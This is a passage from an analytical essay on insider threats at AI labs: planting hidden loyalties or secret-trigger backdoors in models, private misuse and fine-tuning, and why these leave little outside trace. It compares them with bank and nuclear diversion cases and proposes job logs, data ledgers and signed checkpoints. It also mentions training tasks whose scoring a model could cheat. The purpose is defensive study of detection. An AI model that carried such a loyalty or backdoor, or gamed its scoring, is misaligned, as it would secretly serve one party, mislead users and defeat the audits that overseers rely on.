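This depends on knowing who did it. If a lab found that its model favoured the company whose shares Ruben owns, it might suspect any of the company's shareholders, or nobody. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that models could also become loyal by accident, particularly to their own developer's chief executive. An attacker could pass off a deliberate loyalty as one of these accidents. When Grok 4 was found to search for Elon Musk's opinions, for example,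 xAI explained the behaviour as unintended. Whether or not that is true, the behaviour alone doesn't incriminate anyone. Banerjee acknowledges that a foreign state can replace an agent who is caught, and a chief executive may be able to block the investigation.

#### The list of likely principals is short

A hidden loyalty has to favour somebody, its principal, whereas unplanned misalignment could take almost any form. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, including senior officials in a few countries and the heads of AI companies. Including every insider who can affect training adds another 500 to 2,000. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise treats specific principals as a starting point for defence.

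With the 50 conditions and 20 conversations per combination assumed earlier, testing 25 principals would take 25,000 conversations and testing 2,000 would take 2 million. A large lab could run either test. However, even auditors who knew the politician's name got a model to reveal its loyalty in at most 17% of direct attempts.

Testing the longer list could also miss Ruben's plan. He would be on the list, but his model favours a company and may contain no information about him. The lab would also have to test for loyalty to the companies its staff have invested in, and it may not know which ones those are.

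Banerjee's list omits one weakness of loyalties. A model has to recognise its principal to take orders from them, so an auditor could impersonate the principal and see whether the model behaves differently. On the other hand, a principal such as a chief executive already has money and influence and can use them to protect a loyal model, whereas a misaligned model has to acquire both for itself.

### What sceptics can say

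A reader of Banerjee's essay questioned whether "loyalty" means anything for a language model, which lacks a person's continuity from one conversation to the next. Kwon and his co-authors avoid much of this problem by defining loyalty in terms of what a model says and does. Auditors can measure whether a model consistently gives worse advice when good advice would hurt one person, without deciding whether the model feels any allegiance.

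The objection is stronger against a broad loyalty. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* discusses whether such a model should obey its principal's instructions or serve his values, and what it should do when those values conflict or change. None of these questions comes up when a model recommends a share, but all of them do in a plan that takes years and several generations of models, and each new model might answer them differently.

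As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an insider has planted a hidden loyalty in a frontier model. Sceptics can also cite this, but it is weak evidence that the danger is small, because someone who takes the threat seriously would expect to see no cases yet either. Auditors might have missed a loyalty, and Banerjee expects attackers to wait until models can automate AI research.

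The closest recent case is the alleged bugging at OpenAI. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a dismissed employee with trying to intercept private conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he allegedly hid a recorder behind a television to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology. He has not been convicted, and nobody has accused him of tampering with a model.

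The allegation illustrates another objection, that a dishonest employee has simpler ways to profit. Company secrets are valuable as soon as someone obtains them, but a hidden loyalty may fail in training, disappear in the next update or favour a company whose shares fall anyway. Ruben would probably do better by using the lab's models privately. The objection is much weaker for a chief executive or a foreign state that wants lasting influence, because stolen secrets can't give them control of a model that other people trust.

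Estimates of the overall danger are little more than guesses. In his AXRP interview, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called that number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might depend on a couple of doubtful steps, each with a 40% chance, which gives 16% for both, and then wondered whether his estimate should be higher. His estimate also includes coups by a president who openly makes military AI systems obey him, so the risk from hidden loyalties alone must be lower.

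Agreement among the people who warn about hidden loyalties is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them have worked together. Kwon wrote the research agenda with Banerjee, Davidson, Lamerton, Roger and others. Those four produced much of the work arguing that hidden loyalties could lead to catastrophe, and much of the experimental work that supports that argument.

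## How banks and nuclear plants detect insider diversion

Banks and nuclear plants have guarded against their own staff much longer than AI labs have. They count what they are guarding and compare the count with a record that someone else keeps, so detection doesn't depend on catching anyone in the act.

### One payment in two sets of books

In double-entry bookkeeping, accountants record every transaction twice. Suppose a small brokerage keeps its cash at a bank, and a client pays in £1 million. The brokerage's bookkeeper adds £1 million to the firm's cash and £1 million to what the firm owes the client. Assets and debts rise by the same amount, so the books still balance.

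Double-entry bookkeeping catches slips, such as a missing digit, but not a bookkeeper who lies consistently. Suppose a firm pays out £200,000 to cover a trading loss that the bookkeeper wants to hide. He records a £200,000 bank deposit that never happened and matches it with £200,000 of false trading income, which cancels the loss in the books.

The bank keeps its own record of the account, however, and sends the firm a statement. Reconciliation means comparing the two line by line:

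| | Brokerage's ledger | Bank's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from the client | +£1,000,000 | +£1,000,000 |
| Payment to cover the loss | −£200,000 | −£200,000 |
| Invented receipt | +£200,000 | No entry |
| **Balance** | **£1,000,000** | **£800,000** |

The bookkeeper can rewrite the ledger but not the bank's records, so a colleague who gets the statement directly from the bank will see at once that £200,000 is missing.

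Most differences between a firm's records and its bank statement are innocent. A payment recorded on Friday evening may not appear on the statement until Monday, so the person reconciling them keeps a list of unmatched items and investigates any that don't clear within a few days. A false entry can go unnoticed for a while because it looks like a payment in transit.

### Nick Leeson's account at Barings

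In 1992 Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Leeson's job was to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other, which should have carried little risk. Instead he bet on which way prices would move and put his losses in an account numbered 88888.

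Leeson also ran the back office, which processed and recorded the trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry, says this let him alter the details of his own trades and conceal them from his managers.

Leeson still had to find real money. An exchange collects cash deposits, called margin, from traders to cover possible losses, and asks for more when prices move against them. At first he used surplus margin that Barings had collected from its customers. By early 1994 this wasn't enough, so he began asking London for dollars without linking them to any particular customer.

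Leeson also needed the account to look empty whenever anyone checked it. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a later High Court judgment, describes how he did this. A payment from London reached Singapore on 1 October 1992, but he recorded it as arriving on 30 September, in time for the end-of-month accounts. In most months from February 1993, he had staff make false entries on the last day and reverse them on the next.

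The judge accepted that the Singapore auditors, Deloitte & Touche, could reasonably assume an account with a zero balance had no open trades. But they were negligent in accepting the September date without investigating it. They also missed a clue in the 1993 accounts. The exchange's rules required Barings to collect more margin from customers than it passed on, so Barings should have owed its customers more than the exchange owed Barings. The accounts showed the opposite, because some of the margin at the exchange was for trades that didn't belong to any customer.

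Barings' London office could have compared the money Nick Leeson requested with the trades he reported. When the British government published the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that nobody had tried. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of the debate, Barings' managers thought they were lending the money to clients, but they didn't ask why they had apparently lent over £300 million against only about £31 million in collateral.

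In September 1993 the Singapore exchange wrote to Leeson's superiors about 15 breaches of its rules and enclosed a trade ticket from account 88888. According to The Independent, the exchange contacted Barings on 5 January 1995 about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin for the same account, and wrote to a senior manager six days later. Later that month the auditors Coopers & Lybrand found a $75 million shortfall in the Singapore accounts. Leeson claimed that an American broker owed Barings the money. He forged a fax from the broker's managing director but sent it from his home, so it arrived headed "Nick and Lisa", his and his wife's names. The auditors accepted his story within a week, and nobody checked it with the broker.

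The exchanges' demands for cash did more to end the scheme than any of these questions. Japanese share prices fell from mid-January, and the money Barings sent to Singapore reached twice the whole group's capital. A settlements clerk questioned Leeson on 23 February, and he fled that night, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. The bank collapsed three days later.

The demands for cash exposed the losses too late to save Barings. At the end of 1994, the bank had just over £200 million in hidden losses and about £350 million in capital, so it might have survived. Two months later the losses were £827 million, and closing the remaining trades brought the total to £927 million. The exchange could perhaps have acted sooner. According to *Simex Audit Division Came Close To Collaring Leeson, Says Report*, Singapore's government report said the exchange could have spotted signs of irregularities.

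### Jérôme Kerviel's invented trades at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, hid large bets from the bank although he did not run its back office. According to *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's internal inspectors, he bought or sold real futures, then entered invented trades in the opposite direction. The bank's systems combined the two and showed very little risk. The inspectors counted 947 such invented trades.

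Banks normally confirm a trade with the other party, which would have exposed an invented one immediately. Kerviel therefore chose types of trade that the bank confirmed late or not at all. Some had start dates weeks away, and the bank confirmed these only a few days before they started. Others were with one of the bank's subsidiaries, and the bank compared the two sets of books only once a month. He cancelled each invented trade before the bank checked it and entered a new one.

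He also had to hide profits, because his real job couldn't have produced them. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 and selling the same number at €53. Both trades were fake, and together they created a false loss of €22.7 million. By the end of the year his hidden profits were about €1.5 billion.

In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex sent the bank two letters about Kerviel's trading. In one of its questions, Eurex mentioned that he had bought 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance department passed his explanations to his manager to check, who didn't react. Kerviel's trading also moved unusually large amounts of real cash, which his managers either failed to notice or didn't follow up.

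A calculation for the bank's regulators finally exposed Kerviel. In early January 2008, he changed the counterparty on eight invented trades from the subsidiary to an outside broker. On 7 January the risk department saw an enormous exposure to that broker. When he cancelled the trades two days later, the warning disappeared and the department closed the matter.

By then another department had received a copy of the data, which it used to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold. The eight trades were still in that copy, and on 15 January they made the capital figure alarmingly high. Staff spent the next three days asking Kerviel to explain it. He changed his story, naming a different company as the other party, and supplied forged emails as proof. On Saturday 19 January, the bank checked with its contact at that company and learned that the trades didn't exist.

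Kerviel had bet €49 billion on rising share indexes in less than three weeks. Closing the positions cost Société Générale €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting his profits from 2007. The inspectors later compared the futures in the bank's trading system as of 18 January with those held by its depositary, the outside firm that kept the official record of its positions. They found 24 invented trades.

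### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear plants use a similar comparison, but they have to measure a physical material instead of reading a bank statement. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb. From time to time the operator measures the stock and calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

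If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for. The European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines this quantity as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. Theft may explain the difference, but so may plutonium that stuck to pipes or went out with waste, or the small error in every measurement.

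The receipts are especially hard to measure at a reprocessing plant. Fuel arrives as solid rods, and the only figure for their plutonium content at that point comes from calculations about the reactor. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin, the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the plant has to dissolve the rods before it can measure the plutonium. It then measures the volume of the liquid in a calibrated tank and takes a sample to find the concentration. An error in either measurement changes the recorded amount of plutonium.

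The IAEA inspects nuclear plants to check whether countries are diverting material to weapons. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA Bulletin gives this as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Now take a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about as much as Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process. If the measurements have an error of 1%, the uncertainty is:

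8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

That is ten significant quantities. The 10 kg missing in the example is enough for a bomb by the IAEA's standard, but well within ordinary measurement error.

A plant can investigate only differences that are unlikely to arise by chance. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 80 kg, a plant that investigates any difference above 132 kg will have a false alarm in 5% of years. The theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm to only about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the thief would have to take about 263 kg, or nearly 33 significant quantities.

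Balancing the plutonium accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. The plant handles about 667 kg of plutonium a month, so a 1% measurement error is less than 7 kg, and losing 8 kg in one month would have about a one-in-three chance of setting off an alarm. But with 12 tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the plant would have at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. A thief who spread the 8 kg evenly over the year would still have only about a 6% chance of setting off the alarm in any given month. Frequent measurement can also disrupt production, because much of the plutonium is inside the equipment.

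Some critics think the IAEA's standard is too lax. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* draws on earlier work by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and argues for cutting the significant quantity of plutonium by a factor of about eight, which would make the 80 kg uncertainty equal to about 80 significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* goes further and says countries should not run such plants without highly credible assurances that diversion would be detected.

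Material accounting does find large losses. In 2005 accounting staff at the THORP reprocessing plant in Sellafield, England, reported that a large amount of material was missing, and a camera inspection that April found a broken pipe. About 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel, containing about 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities), had leaked into a sealed chamber. Nobody had stolen anything, but the material had been in the wrong place for up to nine months. The company's inquiry partly blamed a complacent culture for the delay in finding the leak.

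A small theft by an insider is much harder to find. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium over several months. The plant expected to lose a few per cent of its uranium in processing, and Smirnov kept his thefts within that allowance. The police caught him by chance when they arrested him with acquaintances who had stolen some batteries.

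### Seals, cameras and environmental samples

Because measurement leaves so much room for error, inspectors also check that nobody has moved the material. They seal each container after measuring its contents. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. Cameras cover places where material could leave a plant, such as the area where cranes lift fuel casks. A camera can record the removal of a cask even if the cask holds too little of the plant's stock for the loss to be noticeable in the accounts.

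Environmental samples can show that a plant has done work it didn't declare. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send the dust to a laboratory, where particles can reveal how highly uranium was enriched or roughly when plutonium was separated. Staff would find it much harder to remove every particle from a building than to rewrite a logbook.

In 1992, North Korea's government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion, but samples and other measurements pointed to several occasions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, says the agency's investigations revealed that the government was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. The investigations did not establish how much more plutonium there was.

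These checks are mainly meant to catch governments diverting material. The IAEA reports how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is, but it does not aim to identify who took it. Catching a thief on the staff is up to the plant and national authorities, who also control access and search people as they leave.

### What the methods need, and where they fail

Bank reconciliation and nuclear accounting both depend on four conditions:

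| Condition | Bank | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity that is conserved or recorded twice | A payment leaves one account and enters another | Plutonium that leaves one place must be somewhere else |
| A second record that the insider can't write to | The other bank's statement | Inspectors' measurements, seals and camera recordings |
| A known correct balance | The two records agree to the penny | Nothing is missing, within measurement error |
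| Someone obliged to pursue a discrepancy | Reconciliation staff and auditors | Plant accountants and inspectors |

A nuclear plant can detect stolen plutonium by checking how much is left, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original complete. But the plant's check covers only declared material. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme before 1991, partly near research sites that the IAEA was inspecting. Even accurate accounts at those sites couldn't reveal uranium that was never recorded in them.

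An outside record protects a bank only if the staff consult it directly. Leeson and Kerviel couldn't change the records of the companies they named, so they forged messages from those companies. Separating traders from the people who check them doesn't always help. An assistant in Société Générale's operations division, which was supposed to check Kerviel's trades, entered almost 15% of the false ones. The bank's inspectors suspected collusion, but couldn't question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts.

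Balancing the accounts does little to reveal diversion when the records always contain small errors. Measurement error causes this problem in plutonium accounts, and banks can have it too. Four months after Kerviel's scheme ended, the inspectors still couldn't reconcile the bank's share positions with outside records, because there were already too many unexplained differences that the bank was still working through. An invented share trade could have gone unnoticed among them.

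Both banks' defences seem to have been weakest in requiring staff to pursue discrepancies. At Société Générale, the staff who ran the checks rarely broke the rules. They asked Kerviel about anomalies and often accepted an explanation or a cancelled trade, because their procedures didn't tell them to go further. No check covered cancelled trades, though he cancelled hundreds.

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, because he could make trades and then record them however he liked. The bank never did so, and he continued to run both trading and the back office until it collapsed six months later.

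## Why misuse and tampering at a lab leave no comparable outside trace

Suppose an auditor wants to catch Ruben the way a bank's staff catch a false entry. The auditor needs something to count, a second record that Ruben can't alter, a correct figure to compare them with, and someone whose job is to pursue any difference. The table applies these four conditions to three of the things Ruben might do:

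| Condition | Private use | Private fine-tuning | Planted loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity that is conserved or recorded twice | Chip time, but not the model itself | Chip time and storage space | None, because a tampered model is the same size as an honest one |
| A second record that the insider can't write to | A cloud company's bill, if the lab rents its chips | The same bill | Suppliers' copies of some training data, and users' copies of answers |
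| A known correct balance | None, because no particular amount of use is correct | None, for the same reason | None, because nobody knows what the weights should be |
| Someone obliged to pursue a discrepancy | Monitoring staff, who mostly look for misbehaving models | Nobody in particular | Auditors, who rarely know what to look for |

### Nothing goes missing

Running a model does not use it up. After Ruben's night of looking for weaknesses in a company's computer systems, the lab's weights and their hash are unchanged. Copying a checkpoint also leaves the original intact, so a stocktake of the lab's official models would show none missing.

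Ruben does use up time on the lab's chips, which is expensive and easy to count but can't be stored. A nuclear plant's accountants can measure a tank again if they doubt a figure, but the lab's auditor can't recount last month's chip-hours and has to rely on logs that the lab's computers wrote at the time.

The lab may not notice the lost computing capacity either. Reflection AI, which develops openly released models, keeps two of the 18 machines in each rack as spares and runs lower-priority jobs on them until it needs them. A small extra job could run in a cluster like that without slowing anyone's work.

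### How a small diversion compares with normal losses

A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies this much computing in a week:

100,000 × 168 = 16.8 million chip-hours

The fine-tune estimated earlier takes a little over four chip-hours, or about 0.000025% of that. At the example reprocessing plant, one significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg out of 8,000 kg a year, or 0.1%.

Whether anyone would notice either loss depends on the normal error in the accounts. The plant's measurements are off by about 1%. Frontier labs don't publish an equivalent figure, but Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much time one large training run lost. The company pre-trained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, and only 77.0% of that time went into training steps that contributed to the final model. The run had to recover from 103 interruptions. The company also used the cluster for other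 purposes for 1.7 days, or about 250,000 chip-hours, and an outside reader can't tell from that label what ran.

If the 100,000-chip cluster lost the same 23% of its time, the two cases would compare like this:

| | Reprocessing plant | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 kg a year | 16.8 million chip-hours a week |
| Diversion | 8 kg | 4.2 chip-hours |
| Diversion as a share of the total | 0.1% | 0.000025% |
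| Normal error or loss | 80 kg | 3.9 million chip-hours |
| Diversion as a share of the error or loss | 10% | 0.0001% |

Relative to the normal error or loss, the fine-tune is about 90,000 times smaller than the theft of plutonium.

Reflection AI knows the reasons for much of its 23% of lost time, though, and narrower measures of waste give lower figures. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of one cluster, jobs that left their chips completely idle took up 2.82% of the reserved time. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster for developing language models where the 16.9% of jobs that failed took up only 0.3% of chip time. Even 0.3% of the larger cluster's week is about 50,000 chip-hours, enough for 12,000 of Ruben's fine-tunes.

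An auditor could also try to balance the computing as a plant balances its plutonium, by working out how much the finished model needed and subtracting that from what the chips supplied. Beam uses 23.4 billion weights for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

At full speed, the 6,144 chips would have finished in 2.8 days. Chips never reach full speed in training, partly because they wait for data and for one another. Reflection AI reports an average of 18%, which gives 15.5 days. But that figure is rounded, and if the true average was 17.5%, the training took about 11 hours longer. The difference is about 65,000 chip-hours, enough for more than 15,000 fine-tunes.

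Someone without the company's own utilization figure would do much worse. According to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, an internal memo put utilization of xAI's roughly 500,000 chips at around 11%. A researcher at a rival company said most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%. The same model could therefore take more than three times as many chip-hours at one lab as at another, even if no one diverted any.

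A much larger diversion would be easier to see. Pre-training a model with 100 billion active weights on 2 trillion tokens would take about 830,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the cluster's week. It might still not stand out in the weekly total, but colleagues waiting for chips would probably notice.

The lab's own records can be far more precise than this suggests, because the scheduler logs every job separately. But the entry for Ruben's fine-tune looks ordinary. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 4 million jobs on two Meta clusters over 11 months. The jobs used more than 150 million chip-hours, or about 38 each on average. Staff submitted about 11,600 a day, and Ruben's job would be one of the smaller ones.

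A theft of plutonium can go unnoticed because the measurements used to account for it are too coarse. A lab's job log could be perfectly accurate and still not expose Ruben, because his job is recorded there like any other.

### No independent record of the correct weights

An auditor could find a planted loyalty by comparison only by knowing what the weights should be. Legitimate training changes the weights at every step, and nobody can say in advance what they should end up as. Developers usually start training from random weights, and *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs of the same procedure with different starting weights produce different, equally valid models.

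Even runs that start from the same weights can diverge because of rounding. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same calculation gives 0 on one type of Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another.

At least one small model, Open-1B, is an exception. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes how its developers made every operation give identical results on different kinds of hardware. They also published the pre-training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so anyone can repeat a step and compare the result. Once outsiders have copies of the hashes, an insider can't change the training history without being noticed.

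This made the model's core calculations several times slower than usual, which would be very costly for a frontier lab. Frontier labs also keep their training data secret, and matching hashes would not reveal data that somebody had poisoned before training began.

### What suppliers and other outsiders could show

Most records of a lab's computing belong to the lab. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that all three relied on developers' own figures for the computing they use, with no independent technical way to check them. Pistillo and colleagues note that the most extensive independent assessment so far was meant to check how much computing went to safety work, but that check was dropped from its scope partway through.

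Other companies do hold some records that a lab's employees can't edit.

#### Cloud bills

To bill customers and detect fraud, cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they take. For a small developer, these records can be enough to expose a single job. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers received two invoices totalling $4,776.50. The main training run cost about $4,765, and a fine-tuning attempt that ran for 3.7 hours on one chip cost about $11. If that attempt had been unauthorised, anyone comparing the invoices with a list of authorised jobs could have found it.

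Ruben's fine-tune costs about $13, a tiny share of the roughly $50 million a week it costs to rent 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each. If the lab has prepaid for a fixed number of chips, the bill may not change at all. As Ansari notes, these records also don't cover chips on a lab's own premises.

Joshua Armbrust's mining added about $45,000 to his former employer's cloud bills for computing the company had not ordered. But Ruben's employer orders fine-tuning every day, so its finance staff could confirm that the cloud company charged for the right number of hours without learning how anyone used them.

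#### Electricity

A 700-watt chip uses about 3 kilowatt-hours during Ruben's fine-tune. Training BLOOM, a large language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. A building's power meter can reveal a big training run, but power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model.

Measurements on individual chips reveal more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to one chip's power supply. Software first learned the pattern of the operator's declared work, which was answering requests and sitting idle. It then detected all 188 test episodes in which the chip alternated between that work and hidden training, typically within three seconds. The method requires a trustworthy recording of the declared work.

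With such a probe, the lab could detect somebody training a model on a chip meant for serving users. But it could not distinguish Ruben's fine-tune from a colleague's on a chip meant for training, and his private use would look like any other request to a model. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour.

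Researchers have proposed similar measurements for checking whether countries obey agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests counting chip-hours with electricity meters attached to the servers, but warns that even honest operators might not be able to account for all the computing inspectors think they used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification meant to show that a large enough share of chip-hours did not go into a large training run. An unexplained 1% might be acceptable for that purpose. On the example cluster, 1% of a week's chip-hours is 168,000, enough for about 40,000 fine-tunes.

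#### Network traffic and trading records

An internet provider can see how much data leaves a lab and where it goes, but encryption usually hides the contents. The provider's records might help expose the theft of a model, but Ruben takes home only a page or two of text.

But if his agents hack a company, they have to connect to its computers. The company's logs may then contain the times of the attack and the network addresses it came from. Those addresses might lead to the lab, or only to a cloud company with thousands of customers.

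Ruben's broker also has a record he can't alter, which shows what he bet on and when, but not how he chose his trades. An investigator who had the broker's records, the victim's logs and the lab's transcripts could probably work out what happened, but three organisations hold them, and none has an obvious reason to contact the others. For private share analysis there is no victim, so the investigator would have only the broker's records and the transcripts.

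#### Data suppliers' records

The companies that sell training examples to a lab may keep copies of what they delivered. Those copies are the closest thing the lab has to a bank statement for its training data. If a supplier delivered 50,000 examples and the lab's copy of that batch has 50,250, someone should ask where the extra 250 came from.

In practice the two numbers would seldom match, because labs remove duplicates, filter out poor examples and rewrite others. Ruben could also add his examples to a batch written by the lab's own staff, which no supplier would have a copy of. If he worked for the supplier, both records would include the poisoned examples, so they would match. Banerjee and Aarne say that ways for suppliers to vouch for their data, such as a record of everyone who handled it, still need research.

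### What users can notice

Users see more of a model's behaviour than any auditor, and an insider can't delete the answers they have saved. Whether they notice tampering depends on how many conversations it affects and how strange the answers look. The expected number of complaints is:

complaints = conversations × share affected × share of affected users who complain

If a service handles 10 million conversations a day, a crude change affects a tenth of them, and one affected user in 1,000 complains, the lab gets 1,000 complaints a day. The edit that made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations was this kind of change, and people identified the problem within hours.

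Ruben's slant would affect far fewer people. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns his company, 1,000 users a day see a tampered answer. Each of them sees a plausible opinion about a company, so perhaps one in 100,000 complains. The lab would get one complaint about every 100 days, and it would look like an ordinary disagreement about a share. The complaint rates are invented, but a subtle change draws fewer complaints because fewer people see it and fewer of those who do have reason to object.

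A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase may never activate for users who don't know the phrase. The first outsider to see its effects might be the victim. If an agent with a backdoor ran a malicious program on a company's computers, the company could find the program and still blame an ordinary hacker or a mistake by the agent.

Outsiders could detect more by pooling their observations. Many businesses that build on a model periodically rerun a set of test questions, so they have dated records of how earlier versions answered. A careless model swap might change those answers noticeably. But a model can answer the same question differently on different days, and labs often change their models and prompts for good reasons, so a customer who finds a difference can't tell whether someone made an unauthorised change.

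### Which acts leave a trace, and where

Someone who says these acts leave no outside trace could mean that no record exists anywhere, that the only records are inside the lab, or that outsiders have records but can't interpret them. Assuming that the lab keeps ordinary logs, this is where each act falls:

| Act | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Private share analysis | Inside the lab, apart from trading records that look normal |
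| Private hacking | Inside, and in the victim's logs, which are hard to connect to the lab |
| Private fine-tuning | Inside only, or also in a cloud bill that doesn't show its purpose |
| Crude prompt edit or model swap | Inside, and in answers that users can recognise as wrong |
| Subtle prompt edit or model swap | Inside, and in answers that users can't interpret |
| Planted slant or broad loyalty | Inside, and in answers that users can't interpret |
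| Backdoor with a secret trigger | Inside only, until somebody uses the trigger |

Most forms of tampering can leave an outside trace, because the public receives the tampered model's answers. Private fine-tuning on chips the lab owns is the least likely to leave one. Private use can leave one only if the model's work affects someone outside the lab.

Evidence that exists only inside a lab may still be enough to catch Ruben, who can't edit the scheduler's log. It protects much less against a chief executive or the staff who run the logging system, since they may be able to change the records or stop anyone from reading them.

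A well-run lab should have some record of misuse or tampering, but one doesn't always exist. Anthropic, for instance, had no log to confirm what the job-deleting agent mentioned earlier was trying to do.

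## Records that would make misuse and tampering visible

The scheduler at Ruben's lab accurately logged his private fine-tune, but the lab has no other records to check the entry against. A lab could fix this by recording the purpose of each job, the origin of its training data, the state of each checkpoint and staff conversations with internal models. It would also have to prevent staff from secretly changing those records.

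### A log of each computing job

The study of two Meta clusters described earlier used scheduler records for 4 million jobs, so basic job logs already exist at scale. To expose private fine-tuning, each log entry also needs the job's project and purpose, the checkpoint it started from, the hash of its dataset and where the new weights are stored. When an AI agent submits a job, the entry should name the person the agent is working for.

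Ruben would have to lie about his purpose, perhaps by calling his fine-tune a test of refusal training, and a colleague could check that claim. If the lab sends each project leader a weekly list of the jobs submitted under their project, the leader can pick out any they don't recognise, as people do with a credit card statement. An AI reviewer could open the dataset and notice that the supposed refusal test consists of examples about shares. The list doesn't help if the leader never reads it or if Ruben is the leader. An administrator of the scheduler could also delete the job's entry.

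Storing an entry for every job would cost almost nothing. Staff submitted about 11,600 jobs a day to the Meta clusters, so at 2 kilobytes per entry, a year of entries would take up about 8.5 gigabytes. The staff time to write the entries would cost more. At one minute per job, this would take 193 hours a day, the work of about 24 people, though software could fill in much of each entry from project plans.

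A job log would miss most private use, because a request to a model already running on shared servers doesn't start a new job.

### A ledger of training data

Banerjee and Aarne want labs to record where each piece of training data came from and every filter or edit they applied to it. The record would include the address and a timestamp for a web page, or the model's name for text written by a model. More than one person would have to approve any change to a dataset.

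Such a ledger can expose examples that somebody adds outside the official process. The lab hashes the data as the training software reads it, and any data missing from the ledger shows up as a mismatch. Examples that Ruben submits through the official process cause no mismatch, but once someone suspects that the model favours a company, an investigator can list every example that mentions the company and see who added it. Ruben could conceal his role by having a model write the examples, unless the ledger also records who instructed that model.

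The ledger would be large but affordable. Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 100 trillion tokens is equivalent to about 100 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. At 250 bytes per entry, the ledger would take up 25 terabytes, compared with roughly 400 terabytes for the text itself.

It is harder to get every step of the process to write to the ledger. In reinforcement learning, much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it during training. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had found that several misconfigurations had caused some of its runs to train on a model's private reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or having scoring that a model could cheat. If a lab can train on the wrong data by accident, an insider can probably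 make it do so on purpose.

Of the models discussed so far, only Open-1B, a small one, has a public record of its training that comes close to this.

### Signed checkpoints

At each planned stage of training, a lab can hash the checkpoint and sign the hash with a secret key. Banerjee and Aarne would include the data sources, training settings and test results in the signed record. These records would expose a model swap or a change to the weights between stages. Anyone who controls the key can sign a false record, so the lab should keep the key in hardware that needs two people to operate.

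Banerjee and Aarne also describe a much fuller record, which could include the weights before and after every training step, but expect it to create major storage problems. Take the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens. If each step uses 10 million tokens, there are 200,000 steps, and each checkpoint takes up about 1.2 terabytes:

200,000 × 1.2 = 240,000 terabytes

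At $20 per terabyte per month, storing every checkpoint would cost $4.8 million a month, nearly twice the $2.5 million cost of training the model. Keeping one checkpoint in 200 would cost $24,000 a month. A hash of every step would fit into about 6 megabytes.

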